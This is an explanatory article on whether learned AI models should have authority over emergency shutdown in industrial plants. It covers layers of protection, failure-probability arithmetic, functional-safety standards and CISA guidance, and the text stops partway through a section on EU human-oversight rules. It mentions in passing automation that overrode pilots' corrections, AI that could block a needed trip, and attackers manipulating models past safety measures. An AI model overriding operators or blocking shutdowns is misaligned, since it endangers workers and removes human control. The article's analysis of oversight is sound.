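# AI safeguards in industrial plants: the risks of relying on them and how much authority AI should have in emergency shutdown

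## How plants are kept safe and what authority an AI could be given

Chemical plants, refineries, offshore platforms and power stations hold large amounts of flammable, toxic or pressurised material. Their owners install several layers of safeguards so that a single failure does not cause an accident. The most drastic safeguard is the emergency shutdown (ESD), which rapidly stops and isolates a unit or a whole plant to prevent or limit an accident. For decades, automatic shutdowns have followed fixed rules, such as closing an inlet valve when the pressure passes a set limit. Companies now also use artificial intelligence to run process units, warn operators and find faults, which raises the question of whether a model trained on data should be able to order, delay or prevent a shutdown.

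Here, an AI safeguard means a model learned from data whose output is used to detect, prevent or limit a hazardous event in a plant. Such a model can miss a real emergency, or it can shut down a plant that is running safely, which costs money and brings some danger of its own. How much either failure matters depends on what other protections the plant has against an accident and what the model is allowed to do.

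### One vessel and its layers of protection

A gas-liquid separator is a closed vessel, common in oil and gas production. A mixture of gas and liquid flows in continuously, and the two leave through separate outlets. PetroWiki's *Separator process control*, an article in an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, explains how ordinary automation keeps such a vessel steady. One controller measures the liquid level and opens a valve to let liquid out. Another measures the pressure. When the pressure rises above its target, or setpoint, this controller gradually opens a valve in the gas outlet, then closes it again as the pressure falls. These controllers and their valves make up the process control system, which is enough to run a separator on most days.

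If the compressor downstream of a separator stops, gas can no longer leave the separator but keeps flowing in, and the pressure climbs. *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association guideline on how reliable safety functions have to be, works through this case in detail. In its example, a control valve sends the surplus gas to the flare, where it burns. The plant needs this valve more than once a year. The valve usually opens and relieves the pressure, which keeps climbing only if the valve sticks shut.

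The next layer is an alarm and a person who responds to it. HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, training and instructions, the figure may fall to one in a hundred. But an alarm helps only if the operator has time to act on it. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association finds that when the flare valve sticks, the pressure rises too fast for anyone to intervene, so it does not count the operator as a safeguard. A blocked liquid outlet fills the vessel more slowly, so in that case the association counts the operator, at one failure in ten, provided that someone has checked how many minutes the operator would have.

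The next safeguard is the safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the separator, a pressure sensor sends its reading to a safety controller, which closes a valve on the inlet if the pressure is too high. Designers usually use a spring to close the valve and a continuous signal to hold it open, so that a cut cable or a power failure also stops the flow. A trip is one activation of a shutdown function, and a conventional trip is one triggered by fixed, inspectable logic.

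A conventional trip stops the plant without anyone's approval, and the operator sees on a screen that it has happened. Machines have stopped plants this way for a long time, so the dispute about AI is only over whether a learned model should also be able to do so.

If the trip also fails, the pressure of the gas opens a relief valve, which directs the gas to a safe place. HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* classes this as "self-acting mechanical" protection, since it needs neither electricity nor software. Where an installation has no such device, or has one that would be inadequate in certain foreseeable circumstances, an additional instrumented system has to provide the protection.

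The last layer deals with an accident that has already begun. Preventive measures "cannot be 100% reliable", as HSE's *Emergency Isolation* puts it, so plants also have gas and fire detectors, means of containing spilled liquid, and an ESD system that acts on whole sections of the site. Kongsberg's *Oil and gas Emergency ShutDown system*, a supplier's product page, lists the typical actions: isolating the stores of hydrocarbons, stopping the flow, releasing the pressure, cutting off electrical equipment. Which action follows which signal is a matter of a cause-and-effect chart that engineers draw up for the installation beforehand. (Offshore engineers often call the trip on a single vessel a process shutdown and keep the name ESD for these larger actions. The question of AI authority arises for both.)

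### Why the safety system has its own sensors and valves

A second pressure sensor on a vessel guards against a fault in the first. If the controller and the safety logic both rely on one sensor and it sticks at a normal reading, the controller does not open the gas outlet, so the pressure rises, and the safety logic does not trip. A single fault has then caused the emergency and removed the protection against it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one cause that disables several safeguards at once, and most of the rules about safety systems are attempts to avoid it.

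According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, a control system should not communicate or interact with any safety system if it is to satisfy the Norwegian regulations. An interface is acceptable only if the company can document that faults in the connected system cannot harm the safety function. Some equipment is still shared in practice. For instance, a process shutdown and an emergency shutdown may close the same valve, as long as they share little more than the valve body and the device that moves it. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *The facilities regulations* (2010) also require, more generally, that a failure in one component or system, or a single mistake, must not have unacceptable consequences. They call for solutions that are as robust and simple as possible, a requirement that a neural network does not easily meet.

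Norway also requires that operators be able to start an ESD by hand, independently of every programmable system. Offshore platforms have a pushbutton for this that works even if all the computers have failed. Whatever authority a company gave an AI there, the AI would have to be unable to interfere with that button.

### Putting numbers on a layer

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard does not work when the plant needs it. Safety valves stand still most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until the next test. If a component fails at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test it every τ hours, a fault goes undiscovered for half the interval on average, so the PFD is roughly λτ/2. The separator's inlet valve fails about 1.9 times in a million hours. If technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, its PFD is about 0.0083.

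In the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's figures, the pressure sensor adds 0.0022, the logic 0.0035 and the small pilot valve that operates the main valve 0.0026, bringing the total to 0.0166. Half of the chance of a failed trip therefore comes from the main valve, and only about a fifth from the logic. HSE also notes that actuators, the devices that carry out the physical movement, are often the least reliable part. Replacing the logic with a flawless AI model would leave about four fifths of the failure probability unchanged. The model might still recognise a hazard that no fixed pressure limit would catch, but the PFD would not include that benefit because it only covers the task the engineers designed the trip to do.

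Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 means a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, SIL 2 between 0.01 and 0.001, SIL 3 between 0.001 and 0.0001, and SIL 4 between 0.0001 and 0.00001. The grade applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a certificate for one component is not enough to establish it. The separator trip has a PFD of 0.0166, which makes it a SIL 1 function.

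A plant can also trip when there is no real hazard, which is called a spurious trip. Designers set limits on both spurious trips and failures to trip, but these aims conflict. The conflict appears in how sensors vote. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, the plant trips if either sensor reads high. Both sensors would have to fail to prevent a needed trip, but a false high reading from either one stops production. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the plant trips only if at least two sensors read high, so a single faulty sensor can neither prevent a needed trip nor cause a spurious one.

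Voting between sensors reduces the chance of failure less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests, because one cause can disable several sensors at once. If two pressure sensors each had a PFD of 0.0022 and failed independently, both would be out of action about five times in a million, making the pair several hundred times more reliable than one sensor. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association assumes that about 6% of such failures disable both sensors together, for example through a shared maintenance mistake. These shared failures alone would disable the pair around 130 times in a million, so adding the second sensor makes failure only about sixteen times less likely.

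To combine the layers, companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

For the separator with a blocked gas outlet, the initiating event is a dangerous failure of the control system, which the analysis puts at 0.0876 per year, or about once in eleven years. The trip has a PFD of 0.0166 and the relief valve one of 0.0048. So

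0.0876 × 0.0166 × 0.0048 ≈ 0.000007 per year,

or seven overpressure accidents in a million years of operation. The blocked liquid outlet, where the operator does count, adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0188 × 0.0048, a little under one in a million. The total of about eight lies within the limit of ten that the guideline uses for illustration. It does not take much to lose that margin. A separator with two inlets needs two valves to close, the PFD of its trip rises to 0.0276, and the blocked gas outlet alone comes to 11.7 in a million.

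The formula is valid only if the layers fail independently. Even the test schedule can break that assumption. If technicians always test the trip and the relief valve together, both are least reliable at the same time, just before the next test, and the accident frequency is a third higher. That would raise the separator's total from eight in a million to just over ten.

A company could easily make the same error on a larger scale with an AI safeguard. It could add a learned fault detector, give it a PFD of 0.1, multiply the estimated accident rate by that figure, and conclude that accidents had become ten times rarer. If the detector uses the same pressure sensor as the controller, a sensor fault that starts an accident also gives the detector a wrong reading, and the real improvement may be close to nothing.

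The conventional figures deserve some suspicion too. They come from records of hardware failures, and they leave out many mistakes in specification, installation and maintenance. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association cites a review of some 12,000 maintenance reports by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, in which such systematic failures turned up much more often than designers had predicted. It also notes that makers' claimed failure rates are often far lower than those seen in the field. The right comparison for an AI safeguard is a conventional system as it performs in a working plant, which is somewhat worse than the one on paper. (The guideline has since moved on: Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for the application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511* are now in their sixth revision, and the calculations above come from the fourth.)

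### What AI can do in a plant

Definitions of AI vary. In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) counts the process control system, the alarms, the SIS and the ESD system as AI because they are engineered systems that acquire, process and apply knowledge. By that definition, AI has been shutting plants down for decades, and the remaining debate is mainly about models learned from data. Wen puts these models in a separate class and described them in 2023 as still on trial in the process industries because the reliability requirements are so high.

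Learned models can have different jobs, and each affects safety at a different point in the LOPA formula. On the separator, a model might choose the pressure setpoint, perhaps a higher one because that yields more product. It would then be part of process control, and its mistakes would change how often the later layers face a demand. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the international standard for SIS in the process industries, which engineers cite as IEC 61511, limits the credit for good control. However well an ordinary control system performs, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or that as a protective layer it reduces risk more than tenfold.

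A model might also act as a soft sensor, using other readings to estimate a quantity that no instrument measures, such as the composition of the incoming mixture. Any error in the estimate affects whatever uses it. HSE prefers safety measurements to be as direct as possible for a similar reason. For example, a gauge that infers liquid level from back pressure gives a wrong reading when the liquid's density changes. Another model might detect anomalies by comparing current readings with normal operation, and alert the operator before any single value crosses its limit. A model might also advise the operator on the likely cause of a problem and how to respond. Both alerts and advice rely on the operator to act, so their value depends on the time available and on how people treat automated advice, including their tendency to follow it when it is wrong.

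The remaining job is deciding whether to trip, where the model's failures count directly toward the PFD and the spurious trip rate. Three Norwegian researchers, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, expect AI to be given this job only "in rare cases". In *AI and Functional safety* (2024), they see more use for AI as an assistant around the SIS, looking for conflicting assumptions in old hazard analyses or sorting failure reports. A company that put a model inside a safety function would have to prepare data, train and test the model, watch for drift (a gradual change in a sensor, the plant or its data that makes the model less accurate) and decide when to retrain. Existing functional safety standards do not cover those steps.

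HSE's guidance is older and more general. It describes parts of the basic standard IEC 61508 as drafts, and it treats even using a learning system for direct process control as novel and in need of its own risk assessment.

Today's concerns about AI in safety systems resemble earlier ones about software. Until the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many doubted that software belonged in a safety system at all. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), lists their reasons: software was less transparent than relays and harder to verify, a fault could stay hidden for years until particular conditions triggered it, and it was too easy to introduce a new fault when changing a program. The industry eventually accepted software, but only after agreeing on how to develop and check it, with the first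 edition of IEC 61508 in 1998.

It is less clear how far that precedent applies to learned models. An engineer can read a conventional safety program and compare it with its specification. Myklebust and colleagues point out that a learned model is specified only indirectly, through its training data, and that the result may be hard to explain. Field experience is also harder to accumulate. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association estimates that it takes about three million hours of operation to be 95% confident that a device fails less than once in a million hours. The makers of a pressure sensor can collect those hours from many identical units, but there are no identical units when each plant trains a model on its own data and then retrains it.

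### Five powers and four degrees of authority

The term "executive power", sometimes used for the authority an AI could be given over shutdown, covers at least five separate powers, and a company could grant any of them without the others.

The most familiar power is the power to start a shutdown. The SIS does this when a reading reaches a fixed limit, and the operator can do it with the pushbutton. An AI with this power could close the separator's inlet before the pressure reached the limit, or in response to a pattern that the fixed limits don't cover.

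The power to choose the shutdown sequence is the power to decide which valves close, in what order, and what happens to the material inside. These choices hardly matter on a simple vessel, but elsewhere they can determine the outcome. Closing valves may not be enough to make an exothermic reactor safe, because it produces its own heat and may need emergency cooling or an injection of inhibitor. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association warns that during some work on subsea wells, disconnecting in the wrong order could prevent the main well-control device from sealing the well. In conventional systems, engineers make these choices in advance and record them in the cause-and-effect chart.

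Conventional trips generally do not let anyone delay or block a shutdown when it is triggered. If the pressure reading passes the limit, the valve closes, even if the operator is certain that the sensor is wrong. An AI that could delay or block trips might prevent many spurious shutdowns, but it could also block a necessary one.

Bypassing a safeguard means temporarily taking it out of service, usually so that technicians can test or repair it. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association recommends that every bypass appear in the control room and that designers consider passwords, automatic records and a time limit. For SIL 3 functions, it recommends that they consider making bypasses impossible. A time limit can be dangerous if it returns the safeguard to service while people are still working on it.

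HSE holds that a trip should not reset itself without good justification, so a person normally has to decide that the plant may restart. Starting up is itself hazardous. On the separator, an adjustable throttle called the choke has to stay closed while operators open the other inlet valves in a set order. If the choke is open when the last valve opens, more fluid may rush in than the vessel can handle, too quickly for anyone to correct the mistake.

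For each of these powers there are degrees of authority. Myklebust and colleagues borrow three levels from aviation: the AI assists a human, the two collaborate, or the AI operates autonomously. For shutdown it helps to divide the middle level, which gives four:

- the AI advises, and a person decides and acts;
- the AI acts after a person consents;
- the AI acts unless a person vetoes it in time;
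- the AI acts whatever the operator says.

Consent and veto rules both let an operator say no, but they lead to different outcomes when the operator does not answer, for example because of other alarms or an absence from the desk. If the AI needs consent to start a shutdown, the plant keeps running when nobody answers. If it can act unless vetoed, the plant shuts down. The effect on safety is reversed when the AI has the power to block a trip, because an unanswered request then lets the trip go ahead under a consent rule but not under a veto rule. A phrase like "the AI acts with human oversight" is therefore of little use until it is clear which power it refers to. Where the pressure rises too fast for a person to intervene, as with the stuck flare valve, consent would come too late and the operator would have no time to use a veto.

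A conventional trip already has authority to override the operator within its narrow task, so this authority is not unique to AI. Wen cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of how badly it can go. In those accidents, a flight-control program with no learned model kept following its fixed instructions despite the pilots' corrections.

There are four positions on how much authority AI should have in emergency shutdown. The first is that AI should stay out of it entirely, leaving it to fixed logic, mechanical devices and people. The second is that AI may take part in the decision, as long as a person has the final word on what it does. The third, trip-only authority, is that AI may start a shutdown, without asking if necessary, but may never delay, block, bypass or reset one. The fourth is that the AI's decision should override the operator's in certain situations where the operator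 is too slow or plainly mistaken.

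## The view that AI should stay out of emergency shutdown

Supporters would give a learned model none of the five powers over a shutdown, and no connection to the equipment that carries one out. They would still let a model choose setpoints, run a distillation column or warn the operator, because a conventional trip backs it up and does not depend on it. If the model makes a bad choice on the separator and the pressure passes the limit, the trip closes the inlet valve, just as it would after a human mistake.

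### What engineers expect of a trip

Engineers expect to specify a shutdown function in advance, test it, get the same response from it every time, and keep it independent of the fault it protects against. Each of these is difficult with a learned model, though some are more difficult than others.

The specification of the separator trip fits in one sentence: when the pressure passes a stated limit, close the inlet valve within a stated time. A reviewer can check the program against that sentence. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions that engineers cite as TR 5469, discusses systems that have no such specification. (Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the identical Indian edition.) Since only the training data specify a learned model, nobody can trace a particular behaviour to a requirement. The report's example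 is a system that has to detect every pedestrian on a road. The goal is easy to state, but it is hard to define every case it covers, such as a person in a wheelchair. It is similarly hard to define every case covered by the goal of recognising a dangerous condition in a plant.

As a result, AI models are harder to test. A technician can apply pressure to the separator's sensor and watch whether the valve closes, and a few tests on either side of the limit cover most of the cases that matter. A model that reads twenty instruments, each with only ten distinguishable levels, has 10²⁰ possible combinations of inputs. Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all, but the structure of its code roughly matches the structure of the problem, so testers can work from both. TR 5469 notes that most models learned from data lack this correspondence, which makes many established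 test methods inefficient or useless.

It also notes that engineers design each protection in a conventional system so that it does not interfere with the others, and then check them one at a time. But adding training data to teach a model about a blocked outlet may change how it responds to a stuck valve, so every correction calls earlier test results into question. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical applications.

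The argument from repeatability is weaker than its supporters tend to assume. A trained network whose parameters no longer change is an ordinary calculation, and it can return the same output for the same input every time on the same hardware. However, engineers cannot easily predict its output for a slightly different input, or for a plant that has aged since the training data was collected. The argument applies fully to models that keep learning during operation, because the model in service is then no longer the one engineers tested.

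Independence is a harder problem because it conflicts with the reason for using a model. A model can recognise a hazard that a single pressure limit would miss, but it must combine many measurements to do so, and most of those come from instruments that belong to the process control system. The company can either let the model share those instruments and accept the risk of a common-cause failure, or install a second set for the model alone, which is expensive and adds equipment to maintain. A conventional trip avoids this choice because it needs only one or two sensors of its own.

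This view reflects a preference for simplicity. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that one can make a design so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. A pressure trip is close to the simple kind, while a neural network is the complicated kind, whatever its error rate.

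### The December 2025 guidance

Nine government agencies from seven countries addressed the use of AI in industrial control in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The oil company BP and several security firms contributed.

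The guidance contains a table of ten risks. Some concern the model and its data: sensor data that are poor or hard to collect, drift after a change in production, decisions that nobody can explain, and unreliability. Others concern operators. False alarms distract them and can stop production unnecessarily, while operators who rely on an AI may miss whatever it misses and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. The remaining risks are that attackers manipulate a model to get past safety measures, that AI makes the whole system more complex, that it is difficult to connect to existing equipment, and that it is hard to produce an audit trail that satisfies a regulator.

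In the most relevant entry, on reliability, CISA says that AI in general "may not be reliable enough" to make critical decisions independently, and that systems such as large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a prompt, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The second warning does not apply to all AI, and CISA does not exclude AI from safety altogether. It places predictive models mainly at the levels of field devices, controllers and plant supervision, and LLMs mainly in business systems. One of its examples is a small pre-trained model inside a local controller that detects anomalies or helps to maintain a known safe state.

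The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the system's response. They add that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They do not forbid such control, and their advice is awkward to apply to a fast trip. When the separator's flare valve sticks, there is no time to involve a human, so a company that wanted to follow the advice strictly would leave that trip to fixed logic.

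CISA's advice on fallback is consistent with keeping AI out of emergency shutdown. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and owners should set performance thresholds below which the plant switches back to non-AI systems. CISA also prefers to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI persistent access to that network. A model connected this way can monitor the separator continuously but has no means of tripping it. These measures help little if staff have forgotten how to run the unit themselves, and a company will only find that out by practising with the AI switched off.

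The document carries weight because of who signed it, but all of its guidance is voluntary. A company that put an LLM in charge of a trip would be ignoring the agencies' advice without breaking any of their rules.

### How far the hallucination argument reaches

CISA bases its firm statement about LLMs partly on their tendency to hallucinate, or produce plausible but false answers. How often this happens varies by model and depends partly on whether the model guesses or declines to respond when it lacks the answer.

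An argument for excluding LLMs based only on hallucination would therefore depend on which model a company bought, and might weaken as models improve. But a low rate of invented answers to factual questions would not show that a model is reliable enough, since nobody can convert that rate into a probability of failure on demand for a trip that works from plant readings. LLMs' makers also usually build in some randomness, so the same readings could cause a trip one time and not the next. LLMs may also be too slow, since a trip may have to act within seconds.

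The argument does not carry over directly to the small predictive models that a plant would more plausibly use. Such a model returns a number or a category, such as "normal" or "outlet blocked", rather than a written explanation, and engineers can count its errors on cases where they know the answer. It can still fail in a way that resembles hallucination, because it returns a result even when conditions are unlike anything in its training data. Unless its designers have added a check, that result looks no different from a well-founded one. The case against small models therefore has to rest on specification, testing and missing data, rather than on evidence that chatbots invent facts.

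### What the 2010 standard discourages

People often cite IEC 61508-3, the software part of the basic functional safety standard, as if it had already settled the matter. Analog Devices gives the usual reading: the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1, and at SIL 1 it is neutral. ("Not recommended" falls short of a ban, since a company may go ahead if it can justify the choice to its assessor.)

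The entry behind this reading is narrower. On its wording, it discourages using AI to repair faults in a running safety system, and it does not address a model that monitors the process and decides whether to trip. TR 5469, which goes through the tables of the 2010 edition row by row, gives the entry's title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The entry is in a table of techniques for designing the architecture of safety software, alongside retrying a failed operation, continuing with reduced functions and reconfiguring the system while it runs. These are all ways for software to keep running after something has gone wrong.

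The age of the text supports the same conclusion. IEC (2000), the first edition of the standard's catalogue of techniques, cites a 1980s paper on using AI to improve software safety, long before anyone considered putting a modern neural network in a plant. According to Analog Devices, the 2010 edition even describes AI as a very efficient support for supervisory actions in diverse channels of a system. The railway industry has had a similar confusion. *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to a railway software standard, would remind readers that a table with an entry on AI and machine learning is primarily about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

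Even with the citation corrected, the standard's ordinary requirements make it hard to use a neural network in a trip. Coding rules and static analysis (examining a program without running it) work for the software libraries that execute a model, but TR 5469 finds coding rules very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal verification hardly possible for a whole AI system. Adequate test coverage of the possible inputs can also be hard to reach. ISO/IEC adds that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. A company objecting to an AI trip under the 2010 edition therefore has good grounds, including better ones than the famous table entry.

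### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 replaces the question of whether AI is allowed with two narrower ones: how well engineers can verify the particular technology, and how close it is to the safety function. TR 5469 expresses this closeness as a usage level.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example on the separator |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A model orders the inlet valve to close |
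| A2 | Inside the safety system, unable to make automatic decisions | A model checks the pressure sensor for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system (B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not) | A model helps to write the trip program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model chooses the pressure setpoint |
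| D | Outside, and separated well enough to have no effect | A model estimates next year's maintenance budget from copied data |

The stay-out position rules out A1 and allows C and D. Whether it allows A2 is less clear. A model that only reports a suspect sensor does not trigger a trip, but if the safety logic ignores every sensor the model flags, the model helps determine whether the plant stops.

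The technology class describes how the AI can be verified. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. In class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently, so TR 5469 offers no way to use the AI at levels A1 to C. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. At levels A1 to C, it also allows only models that have finished learning before they enter service, so a model that keeps learning in operation can be used only at level D.

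Class I can even include a simple formula whose coefficients came from data, provided that engineers can analyse and verify it. Suppose a learning algorithm finds that a weighted sum of two temperatures predicts trouble. An engineer can read that formula, check it against the chemistry and program it as a fixed limit. Supporters of the stay-out view seem to have little reason to object, since their case is about whether people can inspect a rule, not where it came from.

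### The third edition and its status in December 2026

The next edition of IEC 61508 adopts the classes. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the draft of part 1 on which national committees voted in May 2025. It applies to class I software without further requirements, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to use safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs such software. Reliable hardware does not show that the model's decisions are sound, so the draft provides no way to use class III software in a safety function.

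This change allows some learned models to be used in a trip under certain conditions, whereas engineers working from the 2010 edition had to argue from a table about fault correction. It also weakens any claim that the standards reject AI in principle.

A company that wanted to justify a class II trip in December 2026, however, would be relying on an unpublished edition of one standard and a specification still at least partly in draft. The vote on the final draft of the standard's part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The IEC entry for the software part shows the same date and status. In *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association, a British industry group, says it expects publication in early 2027. The first part of the specification, TS 22440, is to contain requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a project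 of the German standards body. The third part is to contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft ended in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

Process plants have their own standard, IEC 61511, which builds on IEC 61508 but does not change automatically when a new edition of IEC 61508 is published. Until the process industries committee updates IEC 61511, an engineer would have to base any argument for a particular plant on the general standard.

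### A learned controller beneath conventional trips

A chemical plant in Japan already uses the arrangement this view recommends. In early 2022 the control-system supplier Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller, trained by trial and error towards a numerical goal, run a distillation column for 35 days. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because ordinary automatic control could not manage the column. The controller took over this work through the plant's main control system. It had to keep the liquid level and product quality steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The SIS and the emergency shutdown system were still responsible for tripping the plant. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over that part of JSR's business, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

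The trial is good evidence that a learned model can do a difficult control job in a working plant, but it provides almost no evidence about emergencies. If the column had dangerous control failures as rarely as the separator in the earlier calculation, 0.0876 times a year, the chance of seeing one in 35 days would be about 0.8%. The trial did not need to provide that evidence, because the case for running the controller was that the conventional protection would work even if the AI behaved badly in a new situation.

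Even with that protection, the quality of the AI still affects safety. Such a controller sits at usage level C, for which the standard example is an AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. Suppose a learned controller on the separator doubled the frequency of dangerous control failures. The trip and the relief valve would be as reliable as before, but the accident frequency for a blocked gas outlet would also double, from 7 to 14 in a million years, exceeding the illustrative limit of 10.

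The figure of 0.0876 a year is already the lowest that IEC 61511 allows for ordinary control, so if the AI halved the true rate, the plant would be safer but the official calculation would stay the same. Supporters of the stay-out view can reasonably see this as an advantage, since it removes the temptation to weaken a trip because the AI seems to be doing well.

### Hazards that no single limit captures

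The most serious objection is that fixed limits can miss dangerous faults. In a cooled reactor where the reaction gives off heat, the cooling flow might fall slightly while unreacted material builds up and the temperature slowly rises, with every reading still within its own limit. By the time the temperature reaches the trip point, the reaction may be producing heat faster than the plant can remove it. A model that compares all the readings might have detected the pattern many minutes earlier. Keeping the model out of emergency shutdown avoids its mistakes but allows accidents that it could have prevented. Even CISA expects that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can move from fixed setpoints towards detecting more sophisticated faults.

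Supporters can reply that a fixed rule can use more than one reading. Once engineers understand the reactor hazard, they can write logic that stops the feed whenever the cooling flow is too low for the feed rate. AI can help them find such rules. TR 5469 describes engineers extracting knowledge from a learned model, validating it and then using it under the existing standards. Engineers use the model in the office, where a mistake causes delay, and the plant gets a rule that people can read and test.

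The model can still raise an alarm for patterns that nobody has managed to turn into a rule, but this part of the reply is weaker because the alarm works only if an operator acts on it. At HSE's figure of one operator failure in ten, even a perfect detector would let about a tenth of these events through to the next layer of protection, along with every event too fast for a person to respond to.

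That leaves fast hazards that involve several measurements at once and that engineers cannot yet describe. If AI stays out of emergency shutdown, only the older remedies are available for such hazards, such as a larger relief valve, less hazardous material in the vessel or a lower operating pressure. They work without anyone having to recognise the pattern in the measurements, but they can be expensive, and some may be impractical on an existing plant. How serious a drawback this is depends largely on how often these hazards occur, which is uncertain.

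## The view that a person should have the final word

To guard against hazards that no fixed rule describes, a plant can let a model recommend a shutdown and leave the decision to a person. On the separator, the model might detect an unusual combination of pressure, level and flow and recommend closing the inlet valve. The valve stays open until the operator agrees. Some supporters of this view would also let the model act by itself after a delay, as long as the operator has a realistic chance to refuse.

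Conventional trips would still operate without human approval, as they do now, so the person would have the final word over the AI's actions but not over the whole shutdown system.

### What a person adds

Operators who walk through a plant can smell a leak, hear a failing bearing or see liquid dripping from a joint where nobody installed a detector. They also know things that never enter the plant's data, such as that a technician is testing a pressure sensor this morning and its high reading does not reflect the actual pressure.

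This is a good reason to keep people in the plant, but it supports their power to start a shutdown more than their power to refuse one. Someone who smells gas has grounds to stop a unit even if the model detects nothing unusual. But a vessel close to bursting may look and sound normal, and hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas found in many refineries, deadens the sense of smell at dangerous concentrations.

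The operator who responds to the model also usually sits in a control room, looking at the same readings the model uses. If the separator's pressure sensor sticks at a normal value, the operator and the model both get a normal reading. The operator can ask a colleague to check a gauge on the vessel, but that takes time and may put the colleague in danger.

Another argument is that people should decide whether to shut down a plant because the decision is a choice between losses. Stopping a unit loses production, restarting it is hazardous, and stopping a power station in winter could leave homes without heating. A model weighs these losses as its designers chose, and it may fail to account for a consideration they forgot.

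However, people already make most of these choices long before an emergency. Engineers who set the separator's pressure limit have weighed lives against production, with time to consult colleagues. An operator with two minutes to decide is not obviously in a better position, especially one who expects to be questioned about lost production if the shutdown proves unnecessary. People could set a model's threshold in advance in the same way.

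The argument for giving a person the final word is stronger when the plant can shut down in several ways and each could hurt someone. Suppose the model recommends releasing gas from a vessel while a maintenance crew is working downwind. Designers cannot list every such situation, but an operator who knows where the crew is can choose a different shutdown sequence.

Supporters also want someone to be responsible for the decision. An inquiry can question an operator and a court can punish one, but neither can do much to a model. However, people are still responsible for conventional trips, even though nobody approves each one. Designers answer for the limit, technicians for the tests and the owner for the plant, and the same people could answer for a learned model.

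Asking an operator to confirm a shutdown can even make responsibility less fair. If the operator has seconds to respond and cannot see why the model recommends a shutdown, the real decisions were made by whoever bought the model, designed the screen and set the number of people on shift. Operators can fairly be held responsible only if they have enough time and information to disagree, and some assurance that managers will not punish them for a shutdown that turns out to be needless.

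### Honeywell's operations assistant

In April 2026, the control-system supplier Honeywell released the Experion Operations Assistant (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, 2026). It is built on the company's distributed control system, the network of controllers that runs a plant from day to day. The assistant combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators about developing problems, but the operators decide how to respond.

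The oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted the assistant before its release. Honeywell says the assistant made its predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would normally have sounded.

A few extra minutes could give the operator enough time to count as a safeguard, for example when the separator's liquid outlet is blocked.

But the figure comes from the vendor, and it doesn't show how often the assistant gave a false warning, how many alarms it failed to predict, how many events the average covers, or how much the warning times varied. If half the warnings came one minute ahead and half came fourteen minutes ahead, the average would be seven and a half minutes, but the one-minute warnings would be nearly useless.

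False warnings matter because serious events are rare. If a unit had ten serious events a year, and an assistant predicted nine but also gave one false warning a day, operators would receive 374 warnings a year, of which nine were real. They would soon have reason to ignore the warnings.

Predicting alarms is also easier than predicting emergencies. An alarm usually sounds well before the trip limit, and operators resolve many alarms with a small adjustment. A model can learn from these frequent events and still be poor at recognising the rare emergency that requires a shutdown.

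CISA warns that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. This does not rule out a product that advises the operator, because the operator still makes the decision. But that reasoning assumes that operators examine the advice before following it, and experience with other automated aids gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the company that uses it, to carry out.

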